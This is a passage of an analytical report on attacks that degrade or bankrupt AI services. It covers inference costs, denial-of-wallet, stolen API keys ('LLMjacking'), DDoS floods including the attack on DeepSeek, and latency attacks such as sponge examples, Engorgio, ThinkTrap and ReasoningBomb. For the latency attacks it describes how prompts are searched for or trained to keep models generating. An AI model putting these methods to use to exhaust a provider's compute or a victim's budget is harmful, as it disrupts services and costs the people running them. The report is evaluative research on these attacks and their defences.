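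These low costs also depend on having many simultaneous users. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, estimate that an H100 needs about 148 of them to make full use of its arithmetic units, and about 4,700 if it runs R1. R1 sends each token through only 8 of its 256 specialised parts, so each part handles only a small share of a batch. They calculate that R1 costs about $21 per million output tokens on a single server with eight H100s, which can serve about 16 people at a usable speed, and $0.26 on a busy cluster of 96.

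Their paper promotes a rival chip, which gives them a reason to make the single server look bad. They also report that the single server could bring the cost down to $9.41 by serving 100 people at 6 tokens a second, which is slower than most people read. The cluster's figure is better supported because it rests on measurements in *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). The SGLang Team, which develops serving software, got 22,300 output tokens a second from each server and put the cost at $0.20. Even on the lower figure for the single server, a university or hospital that runs a large model on its own machine pays about 36 times as much per token as a big operator, and it has much less spare capacity when an attack comes.

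GPU rents also vary, though less than that. Customers of specialist AI clouds were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The list price at the three largest cloud companies averaged $8 an hour in September, according to *From Hype to ROI* (2026). A company that rents extra GPUs from one of those three during an emergency could pay nearly three times as much per token as a company that shopped around in advance.

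### Why operators cannot simply add GPUs

A shop whose website is overloaded can usually rent more ordinary servers within minutes. An AI operator has to find unused GPUs, then load hundreds of gigabytes of parameters onto them. Companies that also train models can use their training servers as a reserve. DeepSeek ran its service on as many as 278 servers at the busiest time of day and returned some of them to research and training at night. During an attack at night, it could have taken those servers back by interrupting some research, but at midday they would already have been serving users.

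Renting more computing capacity became harder during 2026. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, explains in Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* (April 2026) that his firm cannot just install more hardware because data centres take too long to build and customers have already claimed the power available through 2026. The same article reports that token use in OpenAI's API rose from 6 billion a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that by October 2026, H100 chips on one-year contracts cost 60% more than a year earlier, and cloud companies were demanding multiyear commitments with as much as 30% paid upfront. Those terms make renting extra capacity impractical as a response to an attack that lasts only an afternoon.

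The shortage has caused outages even without an attack. Anthropic's API was available 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April 2026, which amounts to nearly 23 hours of downtime. The 99.99% availability that software companies commonly promise would have allowed 13 minutes. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports that Anthropic began to ration use at peak hours, and that on 20 April GitHub, the code-hosting site owned by Microsoft, stopped taking new subscribers for its programming assistant. When a service already fails under its own customers' demand, an attacker needs to add little traffic to disrupt it.

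The shortage may ease, and it is not the same everywhere. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models is growing about 3.4-fold a year while demand for tokens grows about tenfold, but it calls these estimates highly uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind that demand are. Its figures also suggest that at the end of 2025 there was still enough capacity for short and medium-length requests. Li's later *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures faster growth for agent work, though still well short of tenfold. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that around the start of December 2026 brokers were describing AI startups that had rented too many servers and were quietly looking for someone to take them over. Those servers could help an operator planning for next year, but they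 would do little for one whose queue is growing now unless the contract was already in place.

### Uptime or money

Who bears the cost of an attack depends on how the victim pays for computing. A company that owns its GPUs, or leases them for years, pays the same for them whether they are busy or idle. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* looked at more than 15 public cost calculators and found that over 90% ignore how busy the hardware is, taking only the model and the number of tokens as inputs. When a cluster is half empty, the first attack requests add little cost beyond electricity. Once it is full, every further request lengthens the queue, and the company loses money as downtime leads to refunds and lost customers.

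A denial-of-wallet attack increases the bill of a company that pays for computing by use, though the service may stay up. Many businesses build their products on another company's model and pay for each token. Others run a model themselves on cloud servers and let software rent more servers automatically when traffic rises.

If an online shop lets anyone use its chatbot without logging in, an attacker could make it write one 10,000-token answer every second. At $1.50 per million output tokens, the price Wang and colleagues use in their calculations, the shop would owe about $1,300 after a day, and the attacker would owe nothing. One request a second would hardly show up in the website's traffic statistics, so the shop might first learn of the attack from its model provider's bill. An agent that calls paid tools can add further charges. A spending cap would limit the loss, but the chatbot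 would stop answering once it reached the cap, so the attacker would still have caused an outage.

### Stolen keys

The best-documented large bills come from theft. Software sends an API key, a long password, with each request to a hosted model, and the provider charges the key's owner. A login to a company's cloud account can also give access to models billed to that company. The cloud security company Sysdig named this kind of theft "LLMjacking" in 2024 and calculated that it could cost a victim over $46,000 a day with Anthropic's Claude 2 models, and perhaps two or three times that with the newer Claude 3 Opus.

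Those are estimates of what a thief could spend. One victim actually owed $30,000 after three hours, according to MSSP Alert, a news site for security providers, which cites later research by Sysdig. At that rate, a full day would cost $240,000, more than twice the $100,000 that Sysdig gave as the likely upper end.

Thieves at first used models that the victim had already switched on. By the second half of 2024 they were switching on models themselves, according to CyberInsider, so a company could presumably be billed for a model it had never used. On 11 July 2024 alone they sent more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, an average of only about one a second. The models run on the provider's GPUs, so the victim's own machines show none of the extra load that would reveal cryptocurrency mining.

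The trade in stolen access continued into 2025, when thieves targeted DeepSeek's R1 within days of its January release. In a lawsuit made public that month, Microsoft alleged that a group had stolen API keys from US customers and used them to sell access to its Azure OpenAI service through a proxy that disguised where the requests came from.

All this shows that a stranger can run up a ruinous bill, but it is weaker evidence that anyone does so to ruin the victim. Sysdig examined the prompts in one set of stolen traffic and found that about 95% involved role-play. The users wanted a chatbot at someone else's expense and would have preferred the victim not to notice. That may be why MITRE still gives deliberate cost harvesting its lowest grade of evidence, despite the size of these bills. The motive makes little difference to the victim. Theft can also affect availability, because the thief's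 requests count towards the account's rate limit and the provider may then reject the owner's requests.

### What attackers pay

An attacker who uses their own account on a paid API has to pay for the tokens. Wang and colleagues accept that such an attack is worthwhile only if the damage exceeds the cost. Li and colleagues assume the attacker has a limited budget and wants as much output as possible for each token spent.

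Having to pay for requests is a serious obstacle to attacking a large provider. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2025) reports that DeepSeek would have earned $562,027 on the day described above if it had charged its R1 price for every token, about 6.5 times what the day cost. An attacker who added a tenth to that day's load at full price would have paid about $56,000, and DeepSeek would have made a large profit on it for as long as it had GPUs to spare. Anonymous Sudan charged $100 a day for its floods. At the price Wang and colleagues use, $100 buys 67 million output tokens, about as many as OpenAI's API handled every quarter of a second in March 2026.

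The same objection barely applies to a small server. The five long conversations that fill the 48 GB card total 163,840 tokens, which would cost the attacker about 25 cents at $1.50 per million. They occupy the memory only while they last, so the attacker would have to keep replacing them, but the cost would still be tiny compared with the price of a flood.

Many attackers would not pay by the token. DeepSeek's real income that day was far below the theoretical figure, 智东西 explains, partly because its website and app are free. On a flat monthly subscription, each extra token costs the user nothing until the account reaches its limit. Heavy but legitimate use of such plans caused Anthropic enough trouble that it stopped some outside tools from using them, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. When an attacker uses the shop's chatbot or a stolen key, the bill goes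 to the shop or the key's owner.

Free accounts have limits, so an attacker needs many of them. Li and colleagues give ten requests a minute as a typical cap on commercial services. If every request drew a 10,000-token answer, an account at that limit would use about 1,700 tokens a second, and 13 such accounts would occupy one of the servers that the SGLang Team measured. Occupying a fleet the size of DeepSeek's in 2025 would take about 3,000 accounts, or more if the free tier is stricter than the paid one, as it usually is. Creating that many takes some effort, but spammers routinely create more. A stolen key for a large business account is more convenient, because the provider has already given that customer a high limit.

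## Floods of ordinary requests, and how to tell them from overload

A flood can take a chatbot offline without reaching its GPUs, so the attacker may not need accounts or stolen keys.

### Where a flood does its damage

At the network edge, the attacker tries to fill the service's internet connection. One common method is reflection, in which the attacker sends small queries to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers reply to the victim. With CLDAP, a protocol for company directories, the reply is tens to hundreds of times larger than the query, according to Cloudflare (2026). Attackers also use NTP servers, which tell computers the time, in this way.

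A flood can also hit the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name such as chatgpt.com into a numerical address. If the servers that hold a chatbot's address stop responding, many browsers cannot find the chatbot, even though it is still working. DNS floods made up 40% of the network-layer attacks that Cloudflare blocked in the second quarter of 2026.

The login page is easier to overload than the network edge because each login attempt makes a server do some work. Password checks are deliberately slow to hinder attackers who guess passwords. In *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025) place about 10% of the application-layer attacks they analyse in a mixed group that includes floods of login pages. Such a flood mostly affects people trying to log in, and those already logged in may notice nothing.

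Attackers need far fewer requests to overload a service if those requests get past the login and rate limit and reach the GPUs, but to do this they need accounts, a stolen API key or a chatbot that answers anonymous visitors.

### Why a nearly full service slows down so sharply

The simplest model of a queue has one server that handles requests one at a time, in order. Requests arrive at random moments and take varying amounts of time. On average, a request then spends this long in the system, counting both the wait and the service:

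mean time in system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

Suppose the server can handle 100 requests a second. If 80 arrive each second, the mean response time is 1/(100 − 80), or 0.05 seconds. At 95 it is 0.2 seconds, and at 99 it is a full second, 0.99 seconds of which is waiting. Four extra requests a second therefore barely slow a server that was receiving 80, but make one that was receiving 95 five times slower. So a flood too weak to matter in a quiet week could have disrupted ChatGPT in the week of OpenAI's November 2023 developer conference.

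At 100 arrivals a second or more, the formula no longer applies, because the queue keeps growing. With 110 arrivals a second, the queue grows by 10 requests every second. After ten minutes, 6,000 requests are waiting, and a new one waits a minute. If arrivals then fall to 80 a second, the server can clear the backlog at only 20 requests a second, so delays continue for another five minutes after the flood ends.

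Real GPU servers follow this formula only roughly. With continuous batching, they work on many requests at once, and each request runs somewhat slower as the batch fills. Answers also vary in length more than the formula assumes, which makes waits longer. Memory for the KV cache can run out before the processors are fully busy. Many operators refuse new requests once the queue reaches a set length, so users see an error message instead of waiting a long time. Delays still grow slowly at first and then very steeply as the service fills up.

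Retries make this worse, because people reload the page when an answer doesn't come and many programs resend the request automatically. Suppose 95 real requests a second reach the same server and a flood adds 20. Waits lengthen until clients give up and try again, and the server still processes the requests they abandoned unless it detects that they have disconnected. If every client sends each request twice, real users alone produce 190 requests a second, nearly double what the server can handle. The outage would then continue even if the attacker stopped. Engineers call this a metastable failure, and operators often have to turn away real users to end it.

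Cloudflare similarly says that short network floods can set off repeated transmissions and timeouts that take hours or days to resolve. The mechanism is real, though Cloudflare uses it to argue for the always-on protection it sells.

### How large the floods are, and how many hit AI companies

Most public figures on DDoS attacks come from companies that sell protection against them. Each company counts what it blocked for its own customers, so its totals can rise when it gains customers, and they don't show how many attacks caused an outage.

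Cloudflare counted 47.1 million attacks in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024, according to ITdaily's *Cloudflare records 31.4 Tbps attack record in quarterly report*. The largest reached 31.4 terabits per second. Of the total, 34.4 million were network-layer attacks. There were more network-layer attacks than that in the first nine months of 2026, with 23.2 million in the first half of the year and 18.2 million in the third quarter.

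Nearly all of these attacks are small. Cloudflare (2026) reports that in the third quarter, 98% were below 1 gigabit per second, which is still enough to overwhelm an ordinary website, and 96% ended within ten minutes. Attacks above 1 terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third. Cloudflare suggests that police action against four large botnets early in the year may explain the drop, but there were six times as many of these attacks in the second quarter as in the first, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

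Application-layer floods matter more to a chatbot, and Cloudflare measures them by the number of requests it blocks. It blocked 14.4 trillion in the third quarter, slightly below the quarterly average for the first half of the year. So the growth in 2026 was in small network floods, which a large AI company behind a specialist edge network should be able to absorb.

The best figures on AI companies are older and come from Tomé (2025), *Global expansion in Generative AI*, which examined traffic to Cloudflare's generative AI customers from February 2024 to the start of March 2025. Cloudflare blocked 39 billion requests to these customers as part of DDoS attacks, and 82.7% of those requests were to general chatbots. The 39 billion works out to about 3 billion blocked requests a month, compared with nearly 5 trillion a month for all Cloudflare customers in the first half of 2026. The comparison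 is very rough because the periods differ, but it suggests that AI companies received well under 1% of the blocked requests.

Tomé also reports that DDoS traffic made up 31% of all traffic to chatbots and 50.8% of traffic to image generators. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the article's report that Cloudflare blocked just over 2% of all requests to its generative AI customers as potential attacks. The counts are probably more reliable than the percentages.

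Even a small share of the world's attacks can be a lot for one company. The largest application-layer flood in Tomé's data peaked at 523,000 requests a second, in late January 2025. If every request had reached a model and received a 500-token answer, the models would have had to generate about 260 million tokens a second. For comparison, OpenAI's entire API was handling about 250 million tokens a second in March 2026.

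More recent evidence is thin. Yoachimik and Pacheco report that application-layer attack traffic against a sample of leading generative AI services rose by as much as 347% in September 2025 compared with the month before. They link the rise to public worry about AI that month but offer no evidence, and without the starting level it is hard to know whether the rise was serious. Cloudflare's text for the third quarter of 2026 has no figure for AI companies. SiliconANGLE reports that Radware, a Cloudflare competitor, puts the technology sector's share of network-layer activity at 59.4%, but that sector is much broader than AI.

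### The attack on DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later, its assistant replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store, and the company announced the same day that it was limiting registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks", according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. Existing users could still log in. DeepSeek never specified the kind of attack or who was behind it, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025).

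Outsiders measured this attack as it happened, unlike in the ChatGPT case. NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) lists two waves against the chat service, on 20 and 25 January, and three against the API, on 25, 26 and 27 January. They were mostly reflection floods, lasting on average 35 minutes against the API and more than an hour against the chat service.

XLab, part of the Chinese security firm Qi An Xin, found that the attacks on DeepSeek shifted on 27 January to application-layer floods sent through proxies, according to *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Another security firm, 360, dates the shift to around noon that day and reports that it was affecting the service's stability by the early hours of 28 January, according to the Chinese news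 site Huanqiu. On 30 January two botnets for hire, HailBot and RapperBot, joined the attack. XLab counted over 100 times as many attack commands as two days earlier, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025).

Cloudflare reported a flood of 523,000 requests a second against what Tomé calls a "popular Generative AI customer". The flood hit between 25 and 31 January and peaked on the 30th. The dates match, but Cloudflare has not named the customer.

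Three firms independently saw hostile traffic, so someone almost certainly attacked DeepSeek. It is less clear how much of the disruption the attackers caused. NSFOCUS published no traffic volumes, and XLab's hundredfold rise is in commands, which don't translate directly into traffic. The API's developer platform was still unavailable on the evening of 28 January, and a reporter found it closed for maintenance the next morning. A handful of half-hour floods cannot account for all of that downtime on their own. The application-layer floods might, and they began on the day the service ran into problems.

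A rush of new users did too. DeepSeek entered Cloudflare's ranking of generative AI services in ninth place on 26 January and was third by the 29th. Limiting registrations would help against either problem. Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025) reports that DeepSeek stopped selling API credit on 6 February, this time blaming a shortage of server capacity, and attributes the previous two weeks of server trouble to high traffic. The company was probably short of capacity during the attack as well, in which case, by the queueing formula, little extra traffic would have been needed to overload its servers.

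The evidence about who attacked DeepSeek is poor. NSFOCUS infers that the attackers were a professional team because they kept up when DeepSeek moved to a new internet address on 28 January. But the new address had to be public so that users could find it, and the next flood that NSFOCUS recorded came about half a day later. NSFOCUS also names the United States as the largest source of the attack infrastructure, at 20%. In a reflection attack, traffic arrives from misconfigured servers, so a country's share may only show how many of those servers it has. The botnets don't identify the attackers either, because anyone can rent them. XLab later linked RapperBot to the March 2025 attack on the social network X, according to Global Times' *Musk’s X outage linked to same botnet that targeted DeepSeek* (2025).

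Since then, no major AI company appears to have publicly confirmed that a DDoS attack took down its service. Companies outside AI do confirm such attacks. The social network Bluesky attributed an outage of about 24 hours in August 2026 to one, and researchers found a claim of responsibility by an Iran-backed group, according to TechRadar's *Bluesky reveals recent outage was caused by major DDoS attack* (2026). AI companies may be absorbing the floods or not disclosing them. DeepSeek had an outage of more than seven hours in March 2026 and gave no immediate explanation, according to Hindustan Times' *DeepSeek goes down for seven hours in biggest outage since debut* (2026).

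### Three failures in one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within an hour and a half of each other. Anthropic reported errors from 6:23 a.m. Pacific time and xAI, which makes Grok, from 6:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. ChatGPT followed at 7:43. The outage tracker Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, its most in over a year, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*.

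When OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had outages at nearly the same time, the companies gave internal causes, although the timing looked more like a coordinated attack than anything that happened in November 2023. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which it fixed after 34 minutes, and Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue", according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

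Anthropic, one of those partners, had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Anthropic has not confirmed that Memphis was the cause, but the seven-minute gap makes a shared cause plausible. The coding tool Cursor failed too, because it depends on Claude and Grok.

Some users suggested that people locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. The timing fits, since ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the others. The extra users could have made a routing error worse, but no public evidence shows that they did.

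The simultaneous outages on 3 September could also have been a coincidence. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* recorded 22 ChatGPT incidents in the year to that date, with about 22.5 hours of downtime. If Claude was down about 1% of the time, as its API was in early 2026, and the two services failed independently, they would be down together for about 14 minutes a year on average. The overlap on 3 September lasted at least 34 minutes, about two and a half years' worth at that rate. That is unusual but not astonishing, and the expected overlap should be larger if failures cluster in busy hours.

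### Telling an attack from a rush or a fault

In *If it looks like a DDoS attack*, Andriani (2026) argues for more suspicion when a company blames an outage on a fault. Companies have a reason to prefer the words "technical issue", because an attack raises awkward questions from regulators and customers, and "no indication" of an attack on the first day doesn't rule one out. Both points are fair, but Andriani runs a company that sells DDoS testing, and his best example weakens his argument. When flights across the US stopped in November 2026, officials blamed a newly installed router that had made about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. If they are right, equipment can flood a network without an attacker, though the head of the aviation agency has said that the router does not fully explain the failure.

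Good statistics on past outages would help by showing how often attacks are the cause. Researchers have started on this. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) compares incidents in generative AI services with those in other cloud services, and *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (2026) uses language models to extract data from companies' incident reports. But research based on public reports can count only the attacks that companies choose to disclose.

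For a single outage, the most useful evidence is mostly in the operator's hands:

- Traffic that no user would send. A product launch doesn't produce millions of replies from time servers that nobody queried, so a reflection flood is easy to recognise. It may still not be what brought the service down.
- The source of the requests. Yoachimik and Pacheco found that nearly 70% of application-layer attacks came from botnets Cloudflare already knew, and about 20% came from fake browsers or had other suspicious features. Fresh proxies are harder to spot.
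- What visitors do once they arrive. Real users read the answer and ask something else, and Tomé found that they use AI services less at weekends and over Christmas. One attack in Tomé's data peaked at 309,000 requests a second and was over in three minutes, which no launch would be.
- Where the service filled up first. GPUs that are busy with varied conversations point to demand. If they are idle behind a failing login page, the cause is more likely a flood or a fault at the front.
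- What ended the outage. If it began with a software update and stopped when engineers reversed the update, it was almost certainly a fault. If engineers blocked the suspicious traffic and the service recovered while real users kept coming, the outage probably depended on the attack. Neither OpenAI in 2023 nor DeepSeek in 2025 published a result of this kind.

Outsiders can sometimes watch a botnet receive commands, as XLab did, or find the attacker's records later, as the FBI did with Anonymous Sudan. Such evidence can prove that an attack took place but not that it caused the downtime. Reports on sites such as Downdetector show when users noticed a problem, but not why it happened.

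Retries can mislead even an operator with complete logs. Once a service starts failing, thousands of legitimate programs keep resending their requests, often at regular intervals, which can look very much like a botnet. Engineers therefore learn most from the traffic in the minutes before the first errors.

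## Prompts that make a model compute for longer

Latency attacks use a few requests that each take a lot of computation, instead of a flood of requests. Researchers began publishing these attacks two years before ChatGPT was released. They have reported increases by factors of about 2 to several thousand, and much of that range comes from differences in what they measured.

### Sponge examples

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) described the first well-known attacks of this kind. A sponge example is an input that soaks up time and energy. The attack relies on the observation that inputs of the same size can make a network use "very different amounts of time and energy" (quoted in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, 2020).

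Many of the intermediate values that an image classifier computes are zero, and some chips save energy by skipping them. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) explains that a sponge image makes more of these values non-zero, so the chip skips fewer of them and uses more energy. The paper also derives simpler attacks from plain, uniform images, which have a similar effect and take a fraction of the time to make. Little of this applies to chatbots, because ordinary GPU software generally doesn't skip zeros, as Gu and colleagues point out.

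The effects on text were larger. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that the original attack multiplied energy use and delay by roughly 30 on language models whose internals the researchers could inspect. The researchers also attacked a commercial translation service to which they could only send text, and a single input raised its response time from about 1 millisecond to several seconds. The increase was thousands-fold partly because the initial response time was so short.

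Li and colleagues, who developed the ThinkTrap attack, doubt that the original method would work on a modern chatbot. The method attacked translation models by packing many tokens into one input, which burdened the part of the model that links the source text to the translation. Most current chatbots have no such separate part.

Attackers have to search for sponge examples. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which changes to the input would increase the computation. An attacker who can only send queries typically uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of inputs, discards those that need little computation, and combines and mutates those that need more. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) warns that this can take prohibitively long, partly because the model takes longer to process each input as the search finds more effective ones.

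In 2022 a second attack, NMTSloth, targeted the end marker in translation models. A model keeps writing until it produces this marker, and changing one character of the source sentence could be enough to delay it. LLMEffiChecker later applied a similar idea to large language models, by replacing the word that does most to keep an answer short. Li and colleagues argue that such small edits have lost most of their effect because modern tokenisers cope better with misspelled words.

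### How a language model stops

At each step of a chatbot's answer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The answer ends, much as a translation does, when the software picks the end token. If the end token had the same probability *p* at every step, the average answer would be 1/*p* tokens long. A probability of 0.2% would give 500 tokens, and 0.01% would give 10,000.

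Real models are less regular than this. The end token is very unlikely in the middle of a sentence and becomes likely once the answer seems complete. An attacker therefore has to make the model continue past a few natural stopping points or keep it from reaching one.

The most direct approach is to find input that lowers the end token's probability. Another is to induce repetition. Once a model has written the same phrase several times, the most likely continuation is often the same phrase again, and the answer can loop until it reaches the operator's limit. Attackers can also exploit reasoning models, which check their work and sometimes start over before they answer. A problem that keeps producing doubts or dead ends can keep these models reasoning for a long time, and each step may look sensible.

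Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, doesn't seem to solve the problem. Li and colleagues tested ThinkTrap on DeepSeek's R1 at four temperatures and got long outputs at all of them. Their explanation is that a low temperature encourages loops, while a high one makes the model less likely to pick the end token when it should.

### Searching for prompts that run on

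Engorgio, published in 2025, lowers the end token's probability directly. It uses the model's parameters to calculate how changes to the prompt would affect that probability, then adjusts the prompt. The resulting prompt is usually gibberish. Because the method needs the parameters, an attacker can run it only on a downloadable model, though the prompt may also work on others.

There is strong evidence that Engorgio prompts don't transfer well to other models. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried Engorgio prompts of three lengths on ten models to which they could only send text. The average reply ranged from 282 to 731 tokens across the three lengths, compared with 1,158 tokens when the same models answered simple factual questions. Leaving out one model lowers the highest average from 731 to 269. The prompts may still work on the model they were made for, so a company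 that runs a popular downloadable model could still be vulnerable.

AutoDoS doesn't need access to the target model's parameters. It builds up a prompt step by step, using the target's responses to decide which version to develop further. In tests by Liu and colleagues, its prompts averaged 5,215 tokens and the responses averaged 11,585. Very little of that output was reasoning, and nearly all of it was the answers themselves.

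LoopLLM, from late 2025, relies on repetition. Wang and colleagues call it a strong attack, but in their experiments on the small model Qwen3-8B, it barely delayed the start of other users' answers.

ThinkTrap needs only to send prompts and count the tokens that come back. There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, and changing one token can change the length of the answer unpredictably, so Li and colleagues search over short lists of numbers instead. A fixed formula expands each list into a full numerical representation of a prompt, which the program converts into the nearest real tokens, using a public model's vocabulary in place of the target's. An evolutionary algorithm then shifts the numbers towards those that produced the longest answers.

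Researchers tested the ThinkTrap attack in mid-2025 on eight models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral's Magistral, DeepSeek R1 and an OpenAI model that they call GPT-o4. The smallest, Llama 3.2, had 3 billion parameters. They capped each answer at 4,096 tokens and gave each attack a search budget of 10,000 to 100,000 output tokens. ThinkTrap reached the cap on four models with the smallest budget and on the other four within the largest budget. The search cost about 2 cents for R1, 10 cents for Gemini and 44 cents for the OpenAI model. ThinkTrap did better than four rival methods on seven of the eight models, but on Llama 3.2 the older sponge method drew longer answers when the budget was small.

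These results show that the attack takes few resources, but 4,096 tokens is a low threshold for a reasoning model. Liu and colleagues got an average of 6,407 tokens from R1 with puzzles that they treat as everyday use. The smallest budget covers fewer than three full-length answers. A search that succeeds so quickly has had little chance to learn anything, which suggests that long answers are easy to trigger on some of these models. But Li and colleagues found that complex open-ended questions did not reliably produce long answers from R1, so difficulty alone isn't enough, and the kind of question seems to matter.

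Li and colleagues also tested whether prompts made for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, worked on other models. Other Llama models answered them in fewer than 800 tokens. Models from other families that had been through the same training often wrote far more, sometimes over 4,096 tokens. Four unrelated models, including Gemini 2.0, mostly stayed below 800. The weakness therefore seems to come more from the later stage of training, when a model learns how to answer, than from its architecture. An attacker would usually have to repeat the search for each target, but companies that use models trained on the same data may share a weakness without knowing it.

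Li and colleagues could not get the attack to work on many earlier models, such as Llama 2. They attributed this to those models' inability to write long answers, which suggests that models became vulnerable to the attack as they improved.

### Puzzles for reasoning models

All methods that test each prompt on the target slow down as the prompts get stronger, which also slowed the search for sponge examples. Liu and colleagues measured this on a server with eight A100 GPUs, using seven prompts of increasing strength. Testing time rose from 23 seconds for the weakest prompt to 191 seconds for the strongest.

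Their attack, ReasoningBomb, avoids the wait by predicting the length of the reasoning. Once a model has read a prompt, and before it writes anything, its internal state contains some information about how long it will reason. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the length from that state. They report that each estimate takes about 0.2 milliseconds, though this probably excludes the time the 32-billion-parameter model needs to read the prompt, which must be at least a few milliseconds. The estimates are rough but accurate enough to train on. Given two new prompts, the predictor picks the one with the longer reasoning about 71% of the time.

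Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train another model, with 8 billion parameters, to write short puzzles predicted to produce long responses. In early runs it wrote the same puzzle repeatedly, so they added a reward for variety. The trained model writes its puzzles in ordinary language, which makes them much harder to filter out than gibberish.

The researchers tested three versions of ReasoningBomb, which differ in how long a puzzle may be, on seven downloadable models and three commercial ones. The table gives the average number of tokens the models wrote, including reasoning. The ReasoningBomb row is for the middle version, which drew the longest responses overall. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, SimpleBench of everyday reasoning puzzles, and AIME of problems from a US mathematics competition for school students.

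| Input | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Average of all ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 401 | 1,232 | 781 | 1,158 |
| SimpleBench | 4,253 | 1,505 | 2,411 | 4,267 |
| AIME 2024 | 9,591 | 2,222 | 11,534 | 11,926 |
| Puzzles by an untrained model | 20,465 | 6,400 | 15,949 | 13,904 |
| AutoDoS | 32,285 | 8,460 | 18,684 | 11,585 |
| ReasoningBomb | 24,701 | 6,783 | 21,646 | 18,759 |

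The puzzles in the fourth row come from the same 8-billion-parameter model before it was trained for the attack, when Liu and colleagues just asked it for puzzles that would be hard to finish. These drew 74% as many tokens as ReasoningBomb. The training therefore increased the token count by about a third, and anyone with a small free model could get the rest of the effect. Genuine competition problems, which were not written as attacks, drew 64% as many tokens as ReasoningBomb.

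The training made almost no difference on GPT-5. The gap between 6,400 and 6,783 tokens is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt, although the version with the shortest puzzles did better, at 9,746. GPT-5 also wrote much less than Claude or Gemini for every kind of puzzle, perhaps partly because Liu and colleagues ran it at its medium reasoning setting. A method that hides decoy problems in retrieved text produced the longest responses from GPT-5, averaging 11,301 tokens. On Claude, AutoDoS produced more tokens than any version of ReasoningBomb.

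The effect was smaller in absolute terms on the two models without a reasoning stage. DeepSeek-V3 generated 4,148 tokens in response to ReasoningBomb, and Kimi K2 generated 2,688, fewer than it did for the competition problems.

The results for commercial models rest on small samples. To avoid burdening real services, Liu and colleagues used only a tenth of most sets of prompts, which left 15 puzzles for each version of the attack and apparently three AIME problems. They ran each prompt three times, but three problems are still too few to be representative. All three commercial models also date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. The results are good evidence that leading models of that generation would write tens of thousands of tokens in response to a short puzzle, but weak evidence about how much a model on sale in December 2026 would write.

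### Why the reported multiples mislead

For language models, researchers usually calculate the amplification factor from output tokens:

amplification factor = tokens written under attack / tokens written normally

The operator's limit on output length caps how many times longer than normal an attack can make an answer. If a normal answer has 500 tokens, an attack that always reaches the limit produces 8 times the normal output under a limit of 4,000 tokens, and 64 times under a limit of 32,000. ReasoningBomb came close to the cap on Nvidia's Nemotron-3, where its shortest puzzles drew an average of 32,530 tokens under a limit of 32,768.

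The factor by which an attack increases a model's output depends heavily on how much the model normally writes. *VIDDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on video models that puts a small patch in the corner of each frame, and reports that three small downloadable models wrote up to 205 times as much as normal. In the test behind that figure, the model normally wrote 2 tokens, in effect a yes or a no, and under attack it wrote 411, about as long as a few paragraphs. The limit was 512 tokens, so no attack could have scored more than 256. On a different set of questions, the attack raised the same model's output from about 31 tokens to 463, which is more text but only about 15 times as much as normal.

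Tang and colleagues also claim that latency increased more than 15 times. However, they measured a rise in response time from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds, which is a factor of 97. The 15 appears to be the number of extra seconds.

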